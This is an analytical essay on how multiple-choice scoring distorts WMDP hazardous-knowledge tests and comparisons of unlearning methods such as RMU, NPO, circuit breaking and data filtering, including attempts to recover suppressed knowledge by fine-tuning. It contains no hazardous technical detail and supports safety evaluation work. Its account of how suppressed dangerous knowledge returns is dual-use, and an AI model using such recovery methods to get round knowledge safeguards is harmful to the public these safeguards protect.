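Defenders of likelihood ranking usually argue that it takes little compute, needs no grader and gives a useful signal for models too weak to answer properly. The last point has good support. Many of Bondielli and colleagues' small models did better at ranking statements than at answering, and GPT-NeoX-20B's results on ARC-Easy are consistent with this. A developer comparing early versions of a small base model can't use a test that every version fails to tell which version is better.

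Ranking candidate answers saves money when the evaluator only reads off probabilities, but not when models write out their reasoning before choosing an option. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses when they weren't given options, which offset the cost of matching. Pairwise ranking can also be expensive, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates.

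Likelihood ranking needs no grader to mark answers, but it often relies on a language model to write test material. Janeiro and colleagues used one for paraphrases, Bondielli and colleagues for statements, and Hangya and colleagues for distractors. An error in this material affects every model tested, though perhaps not equally.

The defence is weakest for strong models that reason before answering. Likelihood ranking scores fixed text, so these models have no chance to work anything out. Chandak and colleagues suggest this may be why it agreed so poorly with the correctness of written answers to competition mathematics. Likelihood ranking also cannot show whether a model's written answers would pass a fixed threshold, because scores on two tests can be highly correlated but at different levels.

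Hangya and colleagues advise against giving up generation tests altogether. They tried running them only occasionally and using the selection scores to estimate the results in between. When they used three earlier checkpoints as a guide, and plausible distractors where available, the average error was at most 5.4 percentage points on any of the four tasks. The estimates ranked the models almost perfectly on TriviaQA (correlation 0.98) but much less well on GSM8K (0.48).

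## A hazardous-knowledge test that can be partly answered without the questions

These scoring problems affect decisions about safety through WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Academics and technical consultants, including staff of the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built the test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Researchers now use a smaller version, with 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

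### Questions that stand in for secrets

A public test that asked for weapon-making instructions would help spread them, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of dangerous knowledge. They removed anything that experts considered too sensitive.

By analogy, suppose a bakery wants to test whether a model knows its secret recipe without revealing the recipe. It could ask how to keep a sourdough starter alive (a precursor), how a rival bakery makes a similar loaf (a neighbour) or what salt does to dough (a component). A model that fails all of these questions is unlikely to know the recipe, but a model that passes may only have the general knowledge of a good baker.

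Li and colleagues interpret WMDP scores in the same asymmetric way. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. They also designed the test as a target for unlearning, which should lower a model's WMDP score and leave its general knowledge intact. They used letter scoring and gave the models no solved examples.

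The test's developers checked the proxy with 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld from the public test as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy, but the same process produced both sets of questions. If the writers tended to make the right answers longer, for example, they would have done so in both sets, and the scores could agree partly for that reason.

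### Half marks without the question

Suppose the bakery asks "What does salt do in bread dough?" and offers these options:

- (A) It feeds the yeast
- (B) It slows the yeast and tightens the gluten, which makes the dough easier to handle
- (C) It replaces some of the flour
- (D) It cools the oven

Even with the stem covered, B is an attractive choice because it is the longest and most detailed option.

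O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found the same weakness in WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. They also ran a choice-only test, giving three models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%.

Memorising the questions from the web is unlikely to be the main reason models did well on this test. Llama 3.3 scored highest of the three, and its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, about three months before WMDP came out.

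All three models chose the correct option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their results had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so some questions must be much easier to guess than others. O'Brien and colleagues classified the 405 as exploitable through shortcuts and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust.

The robust set still contains some clues. Subtracting the 405 shared successes from each model's total leaves choice-only scores of about 34%, 29% and 27% on the other 868 questions. These scores are above the 25% expected from chance, even though the selection removed every question that all three models got right, including lucky guesses, and kept questions that only two of the three could guess.

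Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut the biology score of Zephyr 7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. A person who knew no biology but noticed the pattern in the lengths could score 46% by using the length rule. Either Zephyr had never relied on length, or the unlearning also damaged its ability to use such clues. A score near 25% therefore reflects more than a lack of biology knowledge.

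Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found a similar pattern in a few of the cybersecurity questions. They removed facts from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it on other facts from the same field to see whether the removed knowledge would return. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions where accuracy rose, and in 14% of the rest. They suspect some of the apparent recovery was guessing.

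The percentages represent only 11 of 21 questions in one group and 1 of 7 in the other. If length were unrelated to the recovery, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would still appear about one time in eleven. Sondej and Yang also looked at length only after a language model, asked to find patterns in these questions, had pointed to detailed answers. They had already discarded questions whose right answers were 60 characters or longer, so their sample is a poor guide to how common the clue is among all 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

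### One model, three scores

O'Brien and colleagues made another version of the biology test for answer-text scoring, where the model can't compare the options' lengths. They used OpenAI's o3 model to find questions that make no sense unless the options are listed, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. Removing these 197 questions left 1,076.

The scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, show how much the choice of version matters:

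| Version | Questions | Options shown | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,273 | Yes | 72.4 | 63.2 |
| Robust | 868 | Yes | 64.6 | 52.8 |
| Answer-text | 1,076 | No | 46.3 | 28.4 |

If a developer required extra safeguards at a raw score of 60%, this model would need them under two of the three versions of the test.

The model's score drops from 72.4% to 64.6% when the 405 guessable questions are removed, because it scored 89.1% on those questions. None of its answers changed. The drop does not measure how many of its correct answers depended on clues, since a model can know the answer to a question that is also easy to guess.

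The drop to 46.3% reflects both a change of format and a change of questions. The answer-text set is not a subset of the robust set, since it still contains at least 208 of the 405 guessable questions. With options, the model answered about 922 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Even if all 197 removed questions had been among these, it would still have had 725 right out of 1,076, or 67%. The change of format must therefore account for at least 21 of the 26 points lost.

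The 46.3% score may understate the model's knowledge, because answer-text scoring can lower scores for reasons other than missing knowledge. Lee and colleagues found a gap of about the same size between letter scoring and answer-text scoring for 22 models on MMLU. A drop of this size is normal on a knowledge test, so it is weak evidence that WMDP is unusually easy to guess.

O'Brien and colleagues ran seven small open models on all three versions. Keeping only the robust questions lowered every model's score by 8 to 10 points but didn't change their ranking. The answer-text version lowered scores by 16 to 26 points and did change the ranking, which matters when researchers use such scores to compare fine-tuned models.

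### Does guessing take biology?

Success on the choice-only test can reflect relevant knowledge as well as tricks. In the bakery's question, someone who has never baked might pick B because it is long. A baker who sees only the options could also choose correctly, by working out that "it" must be salt and that B describes what salt does.

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) illustrate this distinction in *BenchMarker* with the options "soda can", "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil" and "medicine". A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink listed, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. Their tool asks three leading models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and their guessed question differs in meaning from the real one.

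The best language model that Balepur and colleagues tested for comparing the two questions agreed with human labels 82% of the time. The method can also miss a problem, because a model that has memorised a test item could recite its question and appear to have inferred it. The researchers' audit covered 12 benchmarks, but not WMDP.

For WMDP, the best evidence comes from the main experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to hazardous biology filtered out. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept such documents if a classifier judged them acceptable.

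| Training text | 405 guessable questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 49.1 | 34.7 |

Strong filtering lowered the score on the guessable questions by 24 points and on the robust ones by 8.5. This suggests that the models use some knowledge of biology when they guess from the options, because removing biology text should have made little difference to the guessable questions if the models relied only on clues such as length. A general loss of test-taking skill is unlikely to explain the drop, since the weakly filtered model scored only about 1 point lower than the unfiltered one on MMLU.

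Relative to the model's above-chance scores, the guessable and robust questions depended about equally on the filtered text. Before filtering, the model scored 48 points above chance on the guessable questions and 18 points above chance on the robust ones. Strong filtering lowered the guessable score by 24 points, half of its margin above chance, and the robust score by 8.5 points, slightly less than half. The robust score fell by fewer points because it started closer to chance.

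With the weak filter, which let some of the documents back in, the robust score was almost the same as with the strong filter, but the guessable score was nearly 8 points higher. That would make sense if guessing relied on general familiarity with the field, which can help a model recognise a plausible statement without knowing the specific fact. However, each row of the table comes from a single trained model, and an 8-point difference on 405 questions is only a little more than sampling error could produce.

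An experiment with false information supports this. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to make them wrong, then added the rewritten papers to the training data of filtered models. They expected this to suppress the models' knowledge further, but it often raised their test scores instead. Since false text should not teach correct facts, the team speculated that it had made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit clues in the tests.

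In the filtering experiment, the models saw both the questions and the options, so their scores don't distinguish between using biology knowledge to answer the questions and using it to guess from the options. Giving the filtered and unfiltered models only the options would be a more direct test. If both did equally well, the clues in the options would not require biology knowledge. If the filtered models did worse, some of the apparent guessing would rely on that knowledge, and deleting the 405 questions would remove valid items along with faulty ones.

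### WMDP in 2026 model reports

Developers still use the test. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), dated May, gives results for an open model of 32 billion parameters that specialises in code, alongside three other open models from 2025:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | 61.4 |
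| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2 | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Code World Model | 78.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 |

Meta describes WMDP as a proxy for hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and, for biology and chemistry, as a test of "dual-use conceptual knowledge". Meta compares the new model with models anyone can already download, without setting a pass mark, and combines these results with other tests, including practical hacking challenges. Since the new model generally did no better than the others, Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks. It also lists limits on what its tests cover.

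A relative comparison like this cancels out any help that all the models get equally from guessable questions. In O'Brien and colleagues' results for seven small models, removing those questions changed the gap between any two models by less than 2.5 points. Code World Model trails the other three by 5 to 8 points on biology, so it would probably still rank last after a similar correction, if these larger models benefit about equally from the clues. The chemistry result is less certain because Code World Model trails Qwen3-Coder by only 1.3 points, and each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points. Refusals can also lower a model's score even when it knows the answer, but Meta saw them only from gpt-oss-120b, on 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions.

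Of WMDP's questions, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 408 on chemistry. For biology, it uses other tests, several in multiple-response or free-response format. Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, scored 62.4% in chemistry, and the full range across the models tested was 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection AI cautions that a higher score alone does not demonstrate the ability to make or use chemical weapons. The test does not measure whether a model would give a user harmful help or could apply its knowledge to a multi-step task.

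That caution applies to high scores, but Reflection AI also treats Beam's lower score as a sign of "limited WMDP-related capabilities". The scoring method weakens this interpretation. Beam was trained to reason before answering, which letter scoring doesn't allow, so it might know more chemistry than its score suggests. Clues in the answer options could also raise the score, but O'Brien and colleagues audited only the biology questions, so their results don't show how guessable the chemistry questions are.

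The two developers' chemistry scores are also hard to compare with each other. Code World Model's 64.6% is about 2 points above Beam's 62.4%, although Beam has about 16 times as many parameters. Meta scored written answers, using a language model to extract the chosen letter, while Reflection AI used letter scoring. With only 408 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the gap would be inconclusive even if both had used the same format.

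## Methods for removing dangerous knowledge change rank with the format

Researchers also use WMDP to compare ways of keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model. The method that lowers the score most looks best, provided the model keeps its general knowledge. But a method can also lower the score by damaging the skills that a multiple-choice test requires, and some methods damage them more than others.

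### Four methods

Filtering removes documents about a subject before training begins. The filters described earlier used a list of 6,178 terms, which O'Brien and colleagues had a language model compile from scientific papers. Even the version of their filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute needed for training. However, applying filtering to an existing model requires training it again from scratch.

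Circuit breaking alters a finished model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text as it passes from layer to layer. O'Brien and colleagues trained small add-ons at six layers to leave the activations unchanged on harmless text and to turn them at right angles to their original direction on hazardous text. This is meant to scramble the model's processing of the hazardous topic. A second version adds latent adversarial training, in which the researchers disturb the activations to bring out unwanted answers and train the model not to give them.

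RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) is the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. It also changes activations, but it moves them towards a single random direction. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, give the quantity that training minimises, which in simplified notation is

‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖²

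Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is its value in the original model, u is the random direction, c sets how far to move, and α sets the weight on preserving everything else.

NPO (negative preference optimisation) lowers the probability of the hazardous text itself. For a passage x, training minimises

(2/β) × log[1 + (P(x) / P₀(x))^β]

where P is the probability under the current model, P₀ is the probability under the original one, and β is a setting. A simpler method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse and keeps pushing the probability down without limit, which often ruins the model. The pressure from NPO weakens as the probability falls. With β set to 1, a passage that has become ten times less probable gets about 18% of the initial pressure.

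### Filtering against circuit breaking

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering and circuit breaking on two versions of the WMDP biology test: 868 robust questions with answer options, and 1,076 questions adapted for answer-text scoring. They concluded that circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice version and filtering slightly better on the answer-text version. The exact scores are on *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the research group EleutherAI's release page for the models. Lower scores are better, and random guessing gives 25%.

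| Model | Multiple choice | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4 | 24.4 |

The multiple-choice scores given earlier for these models come from a separate breakdown in the paper and differ from the scores here by up to 0.7 points.

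The paper's chart has error bars only for repeated attempts to recover suppressed knowledge, so the plain scores have none. Sampling error gives a rough substitute. If each model's score is treated as an independent sample, the gap between two models has a 95% margin of about 4.4 points on the multiple-choice questions and 3.8 on the answer-text ones. The strong filter scores 5.9 points worse than plain circuit breaking with options and 4.7 points better without them, both outside the margin. The weak filter's gaps are 4.5 and 2.3 points, and the second is well within the margin.

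The reversal disappears when the circuit-broken model has also had adversarial training. That model beats both filters on multiple choice. On answer text, it ties with the strong filter and beats the weak one by 2.3 points. The tie reveals little because both models score at chance, so the test can't measure further loss of knowledge. The margins also don't reflect the randomness of a single training run. The two versions of the test contain different questions, so the format may not explain the whole reversal.

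EleutherAI also released models that combine filtering with circuit breaking, and whether adversarial training seems to help them depends on the format. With the weak filter, adding adversarial training worsens the multiple-choice score from 25.5% to 30.0% but improves the answer-text score from 26.8% to 23.9%. The strong filter shows the same pattern with smaller changes. Only the 4.5-point change on multiple choice exceeds its margin of error, and it does so only slightly.

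Another experiment suggests why circuit breaking might do especially well on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. Filtered models did well, since they could read the answer even if they had never learned it. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed even with the passage. A developer may welcome that, because it also limits what a model can do with documents it finds online. But a low score after circuit breaking can therefore reflect trouble using the question and options as well as missing knowledge. Some recovery attempts also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, which suggests that circuit breaking had left much of the knowledge in the model.

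### Recovered by letters but not by text

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, call multiple-choice formatting "a common confounder" in tests of unlearning. After one recovery attempt, a model scored 53.9% on the WMDP biology questions by letter scoring but 26.3% when the researchers checked its generated answers. An earlier study they cite reports multiple-choice scores of 64.4% for an original model and 29.9% for the same model after unlearning with RMU. By letter scoring, most of the lost score appears to have returned, but the generated answers show little recovery.

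It isn't entirely clear how the 26.3% was measured, because the paper's text describes open-ended generation but the chart's caption suggests answer-text scoring. With answer-text scoring, 26.3% is barely above chance. If the model wrote its answers unaided, getting a quarter of them right would mean that it still knew a good deal. A different type of recovery attempt produced a similar split, with letter scores returning to about the original level and answer-text scores recovering much less, particularly after NPO.

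Feng and colleagues then compared RMU and NPO on the first 100 questions from each part of WMDP, using three definitions of a correct answer. They recorded a success if a limited amount of extra prompting brought out the correct answer. The limit differed between formats, so the useful comparison is with the original model in the same format.

| What counts as correct | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
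| The right letter is the most probable of the four | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| The right letter is the most probable of all possible outputs | Much lower | Much lower |
| The model writes the text of the right answer | Lower on biology and cybersecurity | Higher on most parts |

Neither method appears to do much on the four-option multiple-choice questions, but on the written answers RMU appears to work and NPO appears to make matters worse.

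The difference between the first two rows shows how a change in behaviour can look like forgetting. Suppose an unlearned model assigns 60% probability to a meaningless symbol, 16% to the correct letter B and 8% to each of the other three letters. The model passes the first test because B is the most probable of the four letters. It fails the second because the symbol is more probable than B, even though it still ranks the correct option above the other three.

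The increase after NPO is also hard to interpret as a gain in knowledge, since lowering the probability of hazardous text should not teach a model biology. NPO may instead have made the model easier to steer towards a given text. With only 100 questions per part, some of the increase could be chance.

The material used for unlearning may matter as much as the method. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues applied NPO to multiple-choice questions and RMU to full documents. If the table reports those same two models, it compares training formats as well as methods.

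They recommend that future studies report a score for each model in each format, in a table they call a cross-format leakage matrix. Readers could then see whether a method's apparent success depends on a single format.

### The same facts in four forms

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studies why a method might suppress an answer in one form but leave it available in another. It tests facts about 200 famous people using simple questions, blanks to fill in, multiple choice, and questions whose answers the model must spell out character by character. The multiple-choice items test the same knowledge as the blanks, and the spelled answers test the same knowledge as the simple questions.

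They compared gradient ascent and NPO, which lower the probability of text about a person, with two methods that train a model to refuse. Rejection tuning teaches the model to reply with phrases such as "I don't know", and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer such a reply to its original answer. Their own method, concept redirection, changes the model's internal representation of a person so that it treats Stephen King as Donald Trump, for example. The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the correct answer in Llama 3 8B, as a percentage of its original value.

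| Method | Simple question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 49.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 |
| NPO | 46.8 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 17.3 |
| Rejection tuning | 58.1 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 19.2 |
| DPO | 48.9 | 27.3 | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Concept redirection | 71.5 | 59.6 | 24.5 | 28.7 |

Concept redirection ranks first in every column, although its effect also varies widely. Among the other four methods, five of the six pairs change order between simple questions and multiple choice, one of them by a very small margin. Rejection tuning is the best of the four on simple questions, which resemble its training material, but has almost no effect on multiple choice.

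Ye and colleagues attribute the weak results on multiple choice to the tokens the model has to produce. Training that makes "1947" less probable after a question about Stephen King's birth doesn't make the letter A less probable, so a model that retains the year can still select it. Spelling out the answer also avoids the suppressed tokens.

Guessing also explains part of the gap. With four options, a model that has forgotten everything but still chooses a letter will give the right one a probability of about 25%, whereas the probability of the right word in a blank can fall almost to zero. Counting only the probability above 25%, NPO's reduction on multiple choice is about 30% rather than 20%, still far below the 53% reduction for the same knowledge in fill-in-the-blank form.

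Results for a second model, Mistral 7B, rule out a simple correction for each format. Five of the six pairs of methods again changed order between simple questions and multiple choice, but mostly in the opposite direction. This time NPO and gradient ascent did better on the simple questions, and the two refusal methods did better on multiple choice.

Some of this apparent forgetting was general damage to the model. Rejection tuning reduced the multiple-choice probability by 11.4% for the people Mistral was meant to forget and by 12.2% for the people it was meant to remember, so the removal was not selective. NPO's largest reduction, 79.5% on spelled answers, came with a 71.6% reduction for the people the model was meant to remember. A leakage table therefore needs to include the same formats for knowledge that should remain, so that readers can distinguish targeted forgetting from general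 damage.

### From 76 to 100 by moving the answers

Liao and colleagues found an extreme case with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on hazardous text with ordinary training on text the model should still know. They define a model's unlearning score as 100 minus its percentage of correct answers. On the WMDP biology questions, a model trained with gradient difference scored 76. When they moved the correct answers from position A to position D, the same model scored 100. Plain gradient ascent also reached 100.

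The unlearned model produced nearly the same gibberish for every question, and its probabilities for the four letters barely changed, with a strong bias towards A. If it always chooses A and A is correct on 24% of the questions, its unlearning score is 76. Reordering the options so that A is never correct would make it always wrong and raise the score to 100, while putting every correct answer at A would make it always right and lower the score to zero.

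Other results in the paper support this explanation. On the cybersecurity questions, three methods had identical unlearning scores of 75.34 and identical MMLU scores of 25.71%. Three separately trained models are unlikely to match so exactly unless they all answered every question with the same letter. The near-chance MMLU scores also reveal the problem, because they show that the methods destroyed general knowledge along with hazardous knowledge. MMLU would not detect a model that always chose A on biology questions but answered normally elsewhere.

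Liao and colleagues propose having a language model judge written responses instead. It marks each response from 0 to 10 for avoiding the hazardous content, refusing clearly and offering a helpful alternative. For four of the methods they tested on biology, including their own, targeted reasoning unlearning, the order reverses completely:

| Method | Unlearning score | Judge's average mark | MMLU |
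|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 76.0 | 0.0 | 26.9 |
| NPO | 73.5 | 0.1 | 23.2 |
| RMU | 68.8 | 1.9 | 57.1 |
| Targeted reasoning unlearning | 67.3 | 7.0 | 45.8 |

The judge's scores don't show which method removed the most knowledge. The judge rewards polite refusals, which targeted reasoning unlearning trains a model to write, but a model can refuse to state something it knows. The judge also gave gibberish zero, even for avoiding hazardous content, though gibberish contains none.

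### Mistaking a test-taking skill for knowledge

An evaluator who scores only answer letters can mistakenly conclude that a model has lost dangerous knowledge when it has lost only the ability to pick a letter, as with a model that always answers A. A low score is better evidence of removal if the model still chooses letters sensibly on harmless questions about the same subject, and if its score stays low when the options are reordered.

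The opposite error is to call knowledge recovered when only letter-picking has come back. A useful measure of recovery is the share of the original loss that returns, calculated within one format:

share recovered = (score after recovery − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

Scores in the earlier study fell from 64.4% to 29.9%, so a recovered letter score of 53.9% regains (53.9 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or about 70%, of the loss. But always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full biology test. A model could therefore recover almost half of the loss by regaining only the ability to compare the options' lengths.

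A low answer-text score after recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge failed to return, since even ordinary models often do much worse in that format. If the original model scored only 35%, a recovered score of 26% would be a fairly small shortfall. Evaluators need to test both the original and unlearned models in the answer-text format before they can say how much knowledge returned.

Fluent writing can also be mistaken for recovered knowledge. Liao and colleagues asked a model unlearned with NPO a biology question in English and got gibberish. When they asked it in Spanish, the model wrote readable sentences, which they took as a sign that the knowledge had survived. But the reply they print describes a patient's surgery and doesn't answer the question, so it shows only that the model had regained its fluency.

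### Does success in any format prove the knowledge is there?

One reply is that the disagreement between formats doesn't matter for safety. Someone seeking dangerous information can ask in whatever way works, so success in any format proves that the model still has the knowledge. Feng and colleagues partly agree, arguing that a model has not truly unlearned something if it can still generate it in another format. They also argue that passing a strict test of memorisation is strong evidence of knowledge, while failing one is inconclusive.

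The reply is convincing when a model would be very unlikely to succeed without the knowledge. A model that writes a specific and correct technical answer unaided almost certainly has the information, even if it does badly at choosing the right letter on multiple-choice questions. Ye and colleagues' multiple-choice results are also good evidence that knowledge survived, because the models' preference for the right letter stayed close to its original strength on facts they had known before.

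A rise in a multiple-choice score after a recovery attempt is weaker evidence, because the attempt may have supplied what the model needed. When Feng and colleagues deliberately let information about the test answers leak into a recovery attempt, the score of a small model that had never undergone unlearning rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They also found that practice on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors improved a model's answers about other invented authors, although it had never seen the facts.

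Testing in many formats also creates more chances for a lucky result. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random scores 33% or more about 4% of the time. Across three independent tests like this, the chance of at least one such score is about 12%. An evaluator who treats the best of several small tests as proof therefore needs a higher score threshold than for a single test.

The filtered models are a useful comparison because they were trained on far less of the hazardous text. With one type of recovery attempt, O'Brien and colleagues raised these models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their answer-text scores. They suspect that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. If an unlearned model also improved only on multiple choice, its higher score would be poor evidence that the knowledge had survived.

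## Telling new knowledge from practice with the format

Fine-tuning can teach a model facts as well as how to handle a certain kind of question. Suppose a developer trains a model on geology quizzes and its multiple-choice score rises from 50% to 65%. The model may have learned that Earth's core is mostly iron, or it may have already known that and learned only to connect the word "iron" with the letter B. Researchers cannot tell which happened from a single multiple-choice score. The same uncertainty applies to methods for removing knowledge, and to the gains from instruction tuning that shrink when researchers rank statements by likelihood.

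### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this problem "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The term means using knowledge of how a test works when choosing what to train on, for example by mixing question-and-answer templates into the training text. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's own questions. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

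The remedy they propose for language models is similar. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the researchers estimated the newer models' advantage at equal compute by fitting

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

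Here r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point where scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the gap between them. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and estimated θ again. The material was about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, which requires written answers.

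| Test | Format | Gap before practice | Gap after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Lettered options | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | Written answers | 19.1 | 0.5 |

After practice, none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. Older models gained much more from the practice than newer ones, and some rose from chance level to well above it.

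ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag provide the best evidence that the format was responsible. Under answer-text scoring, the usual method for both at the time, the newer and older models differed by about 1 point or less. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions with lettered options, the gaps grew to 11 to 12 points. If the newer models had memorised the questions or known more science, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

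Switching MMLU the other way, from lettered options to answer text, shrank the gap from 6.8 points to 0.8. Some shrinkage is expected because answer-text scoring brings all MMLU scores closer to chance. In Lee and colleagues' averages for 22 models, the margin above chance was about 40% as large with answer text as with letters. At that rate, a 6.8-point gap caused by a real difference in knowledge would still be nearly 3 points with answer text.

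The researchers also produced the effect on purpose. They gave copies of the older models practice, and the copies then outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups had further practice, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Lack of practice with the format can make a model score below what its knowledge would allow. The Pythia models, trained on text unlikely to contain many test-like questions, scored at chance on MMLU, far below the Qwen 1.5 models, whose training text included instruction data. After equal practice, the two families and Llama 2 followed similar trends. Among older models as a group, MMLU scores first rose above chance at about the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, but after 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about the compute used for the 410-million-parameter version.

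These results compare models at equal compute, so newer models trained with more compute may still know more. Practice can also teach content as well as format. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems presumably improves a model's arithmetic reasoning, so the GSM8K result shows that practice closed the gap between the groups, but not whether the gap was in reasoning or in familiarity with the format. For the multiple-choice tests, the comparison with answer-text scoring makes format the more likely explanation.

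### A gap that practice did not close

O'Brien and colleagues used the same check on their biology filter. If filtering had removed multiple-choice questions along with hazardous biology, the filtered model could have scored lower because it had seen fewer questions in that format. They therefore trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training material. They first screened these documents with their list of biology terms so that the practice would not teach the missing subject. The scores below are percentages on the 868 robust WMDP biology questions.

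| Model | Before practice | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55 | 45.62 | +2.07 |
| Weak filter | 33.87 | 35.83 | +1.96 |
| Gap | 9.68 | 9.79 | +0.11 |

The filtered model gained no more than the unfiltered one. If unfamiliarity with the format had caused the gap, it should have gained more, as the older models did in the earlier study. O'Brien and colleagues therefore concluded that the filtered model most likely lacked knowledge of the material.

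Extra practice with the format had little effect on either model, probably because the final phase of their training had already included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instruction examples with many multiple-choice questions. On MMLU itself, the extra practice lowered the scores by 2 to 3 points.

The gap hardly changed, but the experiment can't rule out a modest contribution from format. If the four scores were independent samples, the change in the gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points. The true margin should be smaller because the models answered the same questions each time. The practice also left out biology, so it would not have helped a model that struggled only with multiple-choice questions on that subject.

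Answer-text scoring supports the same conclusion. When the options were not shown, the unfiltered model led the weakly filtered one by 9.5 points, almost exactly the same gap as when they were. A gap that remains when both models have had equal practice with the format, and when the format changes, is much more likely to reflect a difference in knowledge.

### Two fine-tuned versions of one model

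Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu-3 8B are both fine-tuned from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, the first by Meta and the second by the Allen Institute for AI. Any real difference between them therefore comes from what happened after the base model was finished. O'Brien and colleagues tested both on the three versions of the WMDP biology test:

| Version | Questions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu-3 8B | Llama minus Tulu |
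|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with options | 1,273 | 72.4 | 69.6 | +2.8 |
| Robust, with options | 868 | 64.6 | 61.4 | +3.2 |
| Answer-text | 1,076 | 46.3 | 49.8 | −3.5 |

When the questions include answer options, Meta's fine-tuning seems to have left the model with more biology knowledge than the Allen Institute's did. Answer-text scoring reverses this apparent ranking. Removing the guessable questions doesn't eliminate the reversal, so clues in the options are unlikely to explain it.

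Sampling error could explain either lead on its own. Treating the scores as independent samples gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points for the difference on the full test and 4.2 for the difference on the answer-text version. The swing of 6.4 points between the two versions is slightly larger than its own margin of about 5.5. But the results cover seven models, or 21 pairs, and three of those pairs change order between the versions. With 21 pairs to search, there is a fair chance of finding a reversal that is partly luck.

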